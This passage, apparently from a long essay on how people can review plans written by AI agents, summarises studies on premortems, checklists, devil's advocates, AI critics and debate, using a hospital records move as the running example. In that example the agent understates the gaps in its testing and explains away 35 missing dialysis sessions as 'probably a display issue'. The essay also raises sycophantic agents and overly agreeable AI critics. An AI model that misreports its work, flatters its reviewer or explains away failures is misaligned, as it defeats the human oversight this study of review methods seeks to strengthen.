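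*Problems with Premortems* (Gandhi, Duke and Schweitzer, 2021) makes the most direct criticism. In three studies and a pilot, 2,345 people made predictions about basketball or fantasy football, set themselves health goals, or predicted how many anagrams they would solve. Some did a premortem, in which they imagined that they had failed and listed reasons why. Others imagined that they had succeeded and listed reasons why, or did a neutral exercise. The premortem reduced confidence, especially compared with imagining success. But people who did it also blamed more of their imagined failures on things outside their control, such as the weather or bad luck, and were no more likely to try to improve their results, such as by researching further or changing a prediction.

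A manager doing a premortem might similarly write "power cut" or "half the IT staff were ill". Both could happen, and a good plan should allow for them, but neither would lead her to the repetition rules. She probably needs excuses less than Gandhi and colleagues' participants did, because they were imagining their own failures and the plan is the agent's. The lack of any effect on action is more worrying. If imagining Monday's disaster makes her uneasy but doesn't change the questions she asks the agent, she will only be more likely to reject the plan, whether or not it is sound.

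A simple addition to the prompt could deal with both problems. After each reason for failure, the manager could write down a question to find out whether it applies to this plan. For "Power cut", she could ask about backup power, and for "Some appointments vanished", she could ask, "Which kinds of appointment did you check in the trial copy?" None of these experiments tested that addition.

### Training people to notice the bias

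A hospital might prefer to train its managers once instead of prompting them at every review. Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge (2019), in *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field*, tested whether such training carries over to a decision that people don't connect with it. They had 290 graduate students play a computer game that taught them about confirmation bias and gave them feedback on their own biased choices. The students also solved a business case modelled on the decision behind the fatal 1986 launch of the space shuttle Challenger. Some solved the case before the training and others after, and nobody told them the two were related.

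Trained students were less likely to choose to go ahead, the option that the case tempted them to confirm. Their written answers suggested that they had tested that option less one-sidedly. Unlike most premortem studies, this one measured a decision. The case also resembles plan review, because someone has to decide whether to approve an action on incomplete evidence.

The course timetable, rather than random assignment, determined who had trained before the case, so the two groups could have differed in other ways. The only good answer in the case was also to hold back, so training that made people more cautious would have produced the same improvement as training that made them better at weighing evidence. The written answers count somewhat against caution as the explanation, and a second case in which the right decision was to go ahead would help to test it. The difference matters for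 a hospital that approves mostly sound plans, because added caution could lead it to reject good ones.

### Questions written by an AI system

If the manager is given a list of questions, she doesn't have to think of them herself, and an AI system can write a list for each plan in seconds. In a second experiment, Recchia and colleagues tested whether giving people such a list helps them judge an AI system's answers.

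They recruited 106 freelancers, paid each at least $840, and gave them 48 two-choice questions over several weeks. The questions covered contract law, the law of evidence, surgery, and translation into Lojban. For each question, participants estimated which answer was right, then read an argument for one answer written by GPT-4, a model from 2023. Participants knew that GPT-4 was usually but not always correct, and it was right on 75% of the questions. They then researched the question online for about 20 minutes, without using any other AI system, and gave a final estimate.

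Half of the participants also received six questions to research. GPT-4 wrote these too, after being told that the argument might be false and might overlook something important. It marked each one as high, medium or low priority.

The questions didn't help. People who had them were right 73% of the time, compared with 74% for people who didn't, a difference that could be chance. Both groups would have done about as well by accepting every answer GPT-4 gave.

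The first 67 participants did slightly but significantly worse with the questions (72% compared with 74%). Recchia and colleagues then improved the instructions and offered $15 for each correct answer, and the remaining 39 did no worse with the questions (75% compared with 74%). That may be due to the changes or to the smaller number of participants.

People given the extra questions moved toward GPT-4's wrong answers just as much as people without them, and moved less toward its right ones. In the earlier experiment, reading arguments for both answers had helped people when the model was wrong, so a list of things to look up apparently doesn't have the same effect as an argument for the other answer.

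The quality of the questions was part of the problem. For the 12 problems that GPT-4 got wrong, experts judged that only 28 of its 72 questions (39%) were likely to lead a non-expert toward the right answer. The priority labels were somewhat useful. Experts who couldn't see them approved of 22 of the 43 high-priority questions but only six of the other 29. A reviewer should probably start with the high-priority questions and feel free to ignore the rest.

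One of the Lojban problems shows how a sensible question can be useless. Participants had to choose the better of two translations of "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry", which were identical except that one used "klaku" where the other used "krixa". GPT-4 usefully suggested looking up both words, but it also suggested checking whether the opening phrase meant "At the funeral, I" and whether another phrase meant "can only". Both phrases appeared in both translations, so any answer to those two questions would have had a likelihood ratio of exactly 1, favouring neither translation.

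Someone who looked up the opening phrase and found that GPT-4 had translated it correctly might still have trusted GPT-4 more afterward. Recchia and colleagues suspect that something like this happened throughout the experiment. Participants in both groups were more confident in GPT-4's answers after doing their research than before, even when the answers were wrong and even when money depended on being right. If the research had been informative, their confidence in the wrong answers should have fallen on average. Participants may have treated each true statement they verified as support for the conclusion.

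Another ten people answered the questions using only web searches, without GPT-4's arguments. They averaged 73%, the same as everyone else, but their scores varied much more. Two scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 people in the main experiment, and another two scored 50% and 58%. Ten people are too few to show that seeing the answer first holds good researchers back, but the possibility is worth testing.

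The hospital manager would most likely get her list of questions from the agent that wrote the plan, just as the same model wrote both the argument and the questions in this experiment. If the agent never considered repeating appointments, it may also leave them off the list, and she may then feel that she has covered everything. Newer models can probably write better questions than GPT-4 did, but a better list still won't help a manager who counts every reassuring answer as evidence for the plan.

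### When better questions don't change the decision

The experiments measured different outcomes, so a prompt that succeeded in one may not have passed the test another had to face.

| Prompt | Did people look for different evidence? | Did their judgment change? | Did it become more accurate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions to disconfirm | Sometimes | Sometimes | In one of the two number-puzzle experiments |
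| Considering the opposite | Yes, when testing impressions of personality | Yes, it was less one-sided | Not the main measure |
| Premortem | They found more and better risks in one experiment | They were less confident | Rarely tested, though cadets made fewer errors |
| Debiasing training | Apparently, from their written answers | Yes | Yes, in a case where caution was right |
| AI-written research questions | Unclear | They trusted right answers less | No |

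A prompt that changes only the manager's mood can alter her decision without improving it. A prompt can also lead her to ask a better question, only for her to explain away the answer. Suppose she reviews 100 plans, 80 of them sound, and a prompt leads her to ask question B every time. If she approved every plan, she would make 20 mistakes. If she rejected every plan that got a poor answer, she would make 14. If she excuses half of the poor answers, perhaps because the agent "obviously meant" something else, she approves 13 flawed plans and rejects four sound ones, making 17 mistakes. She therefore loses half the benefit of asking the better question.

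A premortem and considering the opposite could therefore work better together than separately, because they help at different moments. Before the conversation, a premortem can give the manager a specific flaw to ask about. Considering the opposite helps once the agent has answered. If it reports that the trial copy contains one session for the dialysis patient and adds that the other 35 are "probably a display issue", she can ask herself whether she would have accepted that explanation if she had disliked the plan. She could also decide before asking that she will stop the move if the number is anything other than 36, until someone has found the missing sessions.

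## Procedures that do not depend on the reviewer's own questions

The manager can promise to stop the move if the number is anything other than 36, but only if somebody has thought to ask about a dialysis patient. The hospital can make its review depend less on whether she thinks of that question by having the agent give broader answers, giving her a fixed list of questions, asking someone else for objections, or having her write down, before the conversation starts, how she will decide.

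### Broader answers to narrow questions

*The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating* (Leung and Urminsky, 2025) reports 21 studies with 9,906 people on how one-sided searches affect beliefs. In the first study, 768 people rated their beliefs about topics such as caffeine and nuclear energy, then wrote a search term to learn more. A research assistant who didn't know the hypotheses judged which way each term leaned. Most terms were neutral. The share that leaned either way ranged from 9% for crime rates to 34% for the economic effects of coronavirus, and was 25% for caffeine. But the terms tended to lean toward what the person already believed, with correlations between 0.13 and 0.24.

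The correlation rose to 0.34 when 713 people each picked a food or drink whose health effects they were unsure about. Only 8% of them said they had been trying to confirm a belief.

One-sided searches affected people's beliefs through the results they returned. Leung and Urminsky randomly assigned people to search Google for opposite claims, such as "Nuclear energy is good" or "Nuclear energy is bad". On all six topics, people who searched for a claim afterwards believed it more than people who searched for its opposite. The search term alone had no such effect. When 251 people saw identical results under different terms, they ended up with similar beliefs. The results could also affect choices. Of the students who looked up the benefits of caffeine, 52% chose a caffeinated energy drink to take home, compared with 36% of those who looked up its risks.

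Asking people to correct for this themselves had limited success. In one study of 130 people, researchers had some participants do a second search about caffeine, but their final beliefs still followed their initial ones closely (a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.58 after a single search). In another study, 431 people searched for either the benefits or the risks of caffeine, and half of them first considered how the opposite search might have changed their beliefs. The two search groups ended up 1.67 points apart without that prompt and still 0.87 points apart with it.

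Leung and Urminsky then left people's queries unchanged and varied the results those queries returned. In the table, a higher number means a more positive belief about caffeine or about how thinking ability changes with age.

| Topic and tool | People | Belief after ordinary results | Belief after broader results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age, search engine | 770 | 3.28 | 3.88 |
| Caffeine, search engine | 193 | 4.22 | 4.72 |
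| Age, chatbot | 793 | 3.40 | 3.98 |

In the caffeine study, every second result came from a balanced search that the person hadn't typed. The broad chatbot had instructions to cover pros and cons and several perspectives. People found the broader results as useful and relevant as the ordinary ones.

These studies measured whether beliefs changed, but not whether they became more accurate. Leung and Urminsky also warn that broader results can expose people to misinformation, may not sway people with strong views, and don't help someone who only wants a specific fact, such as the Eiffel Tower's opening hours.

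A hospital could require the agent to add something to every answer that the manager didn't ask for. In the earlier example with 1,000 conditions, ten questions about familiar ones had a 2% chance of finding a failure. If the agent also had to check one unusual condition, drawn at random from a list, and report on it with each answer, the chance would rise to about 87%. The hospital would need such a list, though, and an agent left to pick the conditions would probably choose ones it had already considered. A simpler rule would require the agent to end each answer by stating what it didn't check. "The record counts match. I did not open any repeating appointments" is far more useful than the first sentence alone.

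The manager would have more to read and could overlook an important answer among the added material. Something similar seems to have happened in the experiment by Dana and colleagues, where useless interview answers led participants to give less weight to students' past grades.

### Questions written before the plan arrives

With a fixed list of questions, the manager can't switch to easier ones as she comes to like the plan, and she can't stop at the first good answer. In the earlier calculation, requiring two good answers out of three led to about half as many mistakes as stopping at the first good one.

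Employers have long used fixed questions for hiring. In a structured interview, the interviewer asks every applicant the same questions and scores the answers on a common scale. These interviews generally predict job performance better than unstructured ones, but the fixed questions may account for only part of the improvement because the scoring changes too. In the 2010 study of structured interviews, applicants who made a good impression during small talk still tended to get higher final ratings.

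*Before You Make That Big Decision* (Kahneman, Lovallo and Sibony, 2011) provides a checklist of 12 questions for executives who review other people's recommendations. Executives ask themselves the first three: whether the planners stand to gain, whether they have fallen in love with the plan, and whether anyone on the team disagreed. They ask the planners the next six, including what information the planners would want if they had to make the decision again in a year, and whether they can get it now. At the hospital, that question could lead someone to mention that nobody has compared the old and new appointments. The last three concern the plan's forecasts. One of these is whether the worst case is bad enough, and the checklist recommends a premortem to answer it.

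Kahneman and colleagues think people can't remove their own biases but can learn to spot other people's. They therefore designed their checklist to catch mistakes in the planner's reasoning. It helps with the manager's own leaning for or against the proposal only by making her ask questions she might have skipped.

They don't report a test of the checklist. They cite a study by the consulting firm McKinsey of more than 1,000 large investments, in which organisations that worked to reduce bias earned returns up to seven percentage points higher. Those organisations may have been better run in other ways, and two of the three authors held positions at McKinsey. The article also describes three executives, under invented names, who each avoided a serious problem. The best support it offers comes from surgery, where teams that went through a safety checklist completely and routinely greatly reduced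 complications and deaths. But whether a patient has an allergy is a question with a clearer right answer than whether a forecast is too optimistic.

A fixed list also works less well once planners know what is on it. If question B ("What happens if the backup fails halfway?") appears on every form, the agent can include a standard answer in every plan, good or bad. The hospital can avoid this by asking the same question about different cases each time. For example, the manager can draw five patients at random on the day and ask to see their appointments in both systems, which is hard to prepare for.

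Using the list also takes time. Kahneman and colleagues recommend theirs for decisions that are both important and recurring, such as large capital purchases, not for ones an executive would normally rubber-stamp. A hospital that moves records once a decade would have little chance to improve its list, though it could borrow one from a hospital that has done it before.

AI assistance can help people work through a fixed list faster and more accurately. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), people checked court cases against a set of legal requirements, such as evidence that the defendant had agreed to the debt. An AI assistant raised their accuracy by about five percentage points and cut the time per requirement by more than a quarter. People worked through the same requirements with and without the assistant, so the study tested the effect of the assistant rather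 than the list.

### Devil's advocates and real dissenters

The hospital could appoint a devil's advocate, someone whose job is to argue against the plan. The Catholic Church began using one in 1587 to argue against candidates for sainthood.

The psychologist Charlan Nemeth doubts that role-playing works. In Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018), she describes an experiment in which people in groups of four used computers to discuss how much compensation an injured person should receive. They all favoured a low sum. The messages they saw from the others were scripted, and in some groups one member argued for a high sum. She made the same arguments whether this was her real opinion or the experimenter had openly asked her to play devil's advocate.

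People who had faced a real dissenter later listed thoughts on both sides of the case. People who had faced a devil's advocate listed more thoughts defending their original position, as if the exercise had helped them convince themselves.

In a second experiment, published in 2001, Nemeth and her colleagues tried three kinds of devil's advocate: one whose own opinion was unknown, one known to disagree with what she was arguing, and one known to believe it. None of them led groups to produce more or better solutions to a management problem, but a dissenter who had not been assigned the role did, even though she used the same script.

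Because the script never changed, these experiments isolate the effect of sincerity. But Nemeth and her colleagues counted thoughts and solutions, not flaws found in a plan. If an advocate points out that the copy drops repetition rules, the manager can check the claim whether or not the advocate believes it.

In *Productive conflict in group decision making* (2002), 201 employees and managers worked in groups of three. Members of some groups initially favoured the same option, while members of others disagreed. Some groups used a devil's advocate. Real disagreement was better than a devil's advocate at preventing groups from looking mainly for information that supported the option they favoured. Differences in confidence helped explain the result.

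A devil's advocate may still be better than nobody. De Dreu and Weingart (2003) cite a 1990 research summary by Schwenk, who found that people exposed to a devil's advocate made better judgments than people who weren't. A devil's advocate may also work alongside real disagreement. *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment* (Greitemeyer, Schultz-Hardt and Frey, 2008) reports that groups with both were less inclined to keep putting money into a failing option.

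Disagreement also helps when each person knows something the others don't. In *Group decision making in hidden profile situations*, Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues asked 135 groups of three to choose among four job candidates. No member alone had enough information to identify the best one. Groups whose members all initially preferred the same inferior candidate hardly ever found the best one. The hospital is in a similar position. A clerk on the dialysis ward knows that patients come three times a week, and a technician knows how the old system stores repetitions, but neither fact reveals the problem by itself.

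The manager can look for people who already disagree, since she can't order anyone to disagree sincerely. She might ask the ward clerk, who will deal with the patients on Monday, what worries him about the move. Kahneman and colleagues suggest seeking such views in private if the team seems to have suppressed them. They also warn that an employee whose main job is to criticise colleagues quickly loses influence, so companies should rotate the role or bring in outsiders.

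The clerk may help even if his worry proves unfounded. In Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth cites experiments in which one person's challenge to a unanimous majority freed the others, even when the challenger was wrong.

### A second AI system as critic

A second AI system can produce objections in minutes, and no colleague has to risk annoying the manager. Such systems find many real errors. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and had leading AI models and two commercial review tools look for them. The best system caught 71, the worst caught 30, and all the systems together caught 93.

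All seven errors that every system missed were omissions, where Litvak had deleted information instead of inserting a mistake. The hospital plan also has an omission: the summary never mentions repeating appointments. A critic that receives only the summary may miss this for the same reason the manager does, so she should also give it access to the old system or a list of the appointment types in that system.

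Litvak didn't measure false alarms, meaning objections to things that are fine. These can add up when a hospital combines several critics. If each of five critics raised a false alarm on 20% of sound plans, independently of the others, 67% of sound plans would get at least one.

An AI critic can also be too agreeable. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) found that AI critics endorsed wrong solutions more often than they invented objections to right ones. AI judges that wrongly accepted a solution to an abstract puzzle had nearly always adopted its proposed rule and rerun its worked examples, without testing the rule on the case they had to judge. A hospital critic that counts the records in the trial copy again would likewise repeat the agent's own check.

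People mark more problems when they can see an AI system's findings. In *Multimodal Judges Flag, Humans Decide* (2026), reviewers checked AI-generated video advertisements for mistakes in how they showed the product. A majority of reviewers marked 58% of scenes as wrong with the findings on screen, compared with an average of 26% marked by reviewers when the findings were hidden. Reviews also took longer with the findings visible, with a median of 4.1 minutes compared with 2.9. One reviewer's attention had faded without the findings, so some of the extra marks were probably for real mistakes. But the comparison doesn't show how many were false alarms.

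According to *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026), McAleese and colleagues found in 2024 that AI critics caught more bugs in computer code than unaided people did, but also reported bugs that didn't exist. A person working with a critic reported fewer of these false bugs than the critic did alone, which suggests that people filter out some of them.

People find this harder when they can't check an objection themselves. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, asked 68 people to judge claims about COVID-19. Each person recorded a verdict, questioned an AI system that argued for a randomly chosen side, and then gave a final verdict. About half the time, the system argued against the person's first verdict, as a devil's advocate would.

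| What the AI system did | Wrong verdicts that people corrected | Right verdicts that people kept |
|---|---|---|
| Argued for the person's verdict | 18.9% | 89.6% |
| Argued against it | 74.7% | 49.3% |

The opposing system led people to correct three-quarters of their wrong verdicts but also to abandon half of their right ones. Because more of their initial verdicts were right than wrong, their accuracy fell from 62.8% to 58.7%.

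The damage would be worse for a manager who reviews mostly sound plans. Suppose she leans toward approving 100 plans, 80 of them sound, and gives way to a critic at the same rates. She would reject 15 of the 20 flawed plans, but also 41 of the sound ones. Including the 5 flawed plans she still approved, she would make 46 mistakes, compared with 20 if she had approved everything.

Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% when two AI systems argued opposite sides. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) also found that people's accuracy improved with two opposing systems but not with one. The hospital can arrange something similar, because the agent has already argued for its plan. The manager should let the agent answer each objection, and preferably settle the matter by checking the records rather than judging who argues better.

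Conflicting advice can keep people from adopting a correct answer. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), people answering questions with two AI systems switched to the systems' answer 82% of the time when both gave the same correct answer. When the systems disagreed, people switched only 45% of the time, even when one was right. But *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) found that one dissenting system in a panel relieved some of the pressure to conform, and people kept more of their own correct answers.

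An AI devil's advocate seems to help groups less. *Who Does What?* (2026) describes a study in which one designed mainly to challenge the majority had little effect on how well groups used AI advice. In *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025), participants described the AI critic's effect on decisions as subtle, but a junior group member said it made them feel less alone in disagreeing. That could matter to a ward clerk nervous about contradicting a manager.

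### Writing down what would reverse the verdict

Before she asks anything, the manager could also write down a provisional verdict and the answers that would change it. She might write, "I am 80% confident in the plan. I will stop the move if any patient has fewer sessions in the trial copy than in the old system, or if nobody has tested going back." This makes a poor answer harder to excuse and forces her to work out what a flawed plan would look like, which people in the experiments by Doherty and colleagues often failed to do.

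The benefit depends on how many poor answers she would otherwise excuse. In the earlier example of 100 plans, if she excuses a share h of the poor answers to question B, she approves 6 + 14h flawed plans and rejects 8(1 − h) sound ones, for a total of 14 + 6h mistakes. Written conditions that reduced h from 0.5 to 0.1 would cut her mistakes from 17 to between 14 and 15.

But writing down a verdict could also make her more attached to it, so she might excuse more poor answers. If h rose to 0.8, she would make almost 19 mistakes.

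Rahman and colleagues come close to testing this, because their participants recorded a verdict and a confidence level before the conversation. In the two-sided debates, people with mainstream views on COVID-19 still switched verdicts 24% of the time, and sceptics 28%. However, people who were confident in a wrong verdict corrected it 33% of the time after a debate, compared with 62% for those with little confidence. Confident people may have had firmer opinions all along. Since everyone recorded a verdict, the experiment can't show whether recording it made anyone more stubborn. Participants also didn't have to say in advance what would change their minds.

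The case for written conditions therefore rests on reasoning. A hospital or a researcher could test them by randomly assigning reviewers to write nothing, a verdict alone, or a verdict with conditions, then giving them both sound and flawed plans, so that general pessimism wouldn't be mistaken for better judgment.

Until then, the manager can write a probability instead of "approve", which makes it easier to change her mind, and keep the note private. Kahneman and colleagues argue that a decision maker who signals a preference early effectively joins the team making the proposal and can no longer judge it. A sycophantic agent may also tailor its answers to a verdict it has seen. If the clinics have already printed the new timetable, it is probably too late for her to seem neutral.

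### A review of the hospital plan

The hospital could combine these steps in the week before the move.

| Step | What the manager does | What supports it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Writes down her confidence and the answers that would stop the move, and keeps the note private | Reasoning |
| 2 | Asks every question on a fixed list for moving records | Experience in hiring and surgery, applied by analogy |
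| 3 | Has the agent end each answer with what it didn't check | Experiments showing that broader answers change beliefs, but not that they expose flaws |
| 4 | Asks a ward clerk who has doubts about the move | Experiments on how groups think and search for information |
| 5 | Has a second AI system look for omissions, and lets the agent reply | Experiments on finding errors, with little evidence on false alarms |
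| 6 | Compares randomly chosen appointments in both systems | Probability |
| 7 | Decides according to her note | Reasoning |

On Tuesday the manager writes that she is 80% confident and will stop the move if any appointment has a different number of sessions in the two systems. The first question on the hospital's list is "Which kinds of appointment does the old system hold, and how many of each did you open in the trial copy?" The agent lists single appointments, repeating ones and ones that two clinics share. It says it opened 200 single appointments and only counted the other records.

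That answer doesn't prove the plan is flawed, since a sound plan could have the same gap in its testing. But the manager can use it to decide where to look, even if she has never heard of repetition rules. The ward clerk gives her another reason to look when he says he is worried about his dialysis patients.

The second AI system has the list of appointment types as well as the summary, and it raises six objections. One is that nobody compared repeating appointments. Another is that the new system might use a different time zone, which the agent answers by showing the same appointment time in both systems. The manager spends an hour on the objections, and four of them turn out to be false alarms.

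The manager then asks a technician to draw 20 repeating appointments at random from the old system and find them in the trial copy. The first belongs to a dialysis patient, who has 36 sessions in the old system and one in the new. The agent suggests this may be a display issue. The manager might have accepted that on another day, but she follows the instruction in her note to stop and postpones the move.

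The agent finds that the copying step drops the repetition rule, fixes the step and runs a second trial. The technician draws another 20 repeating appointments, and all of them match. If the corrected step still failed for one repeating appointment in ten, a sample of 20 would have had an 88% chance of including at least one failure. He does the same for appointments that two clinics share, and for shared appointments that also repeat, because a mistake could affect only appointments that are both shared and repeating.
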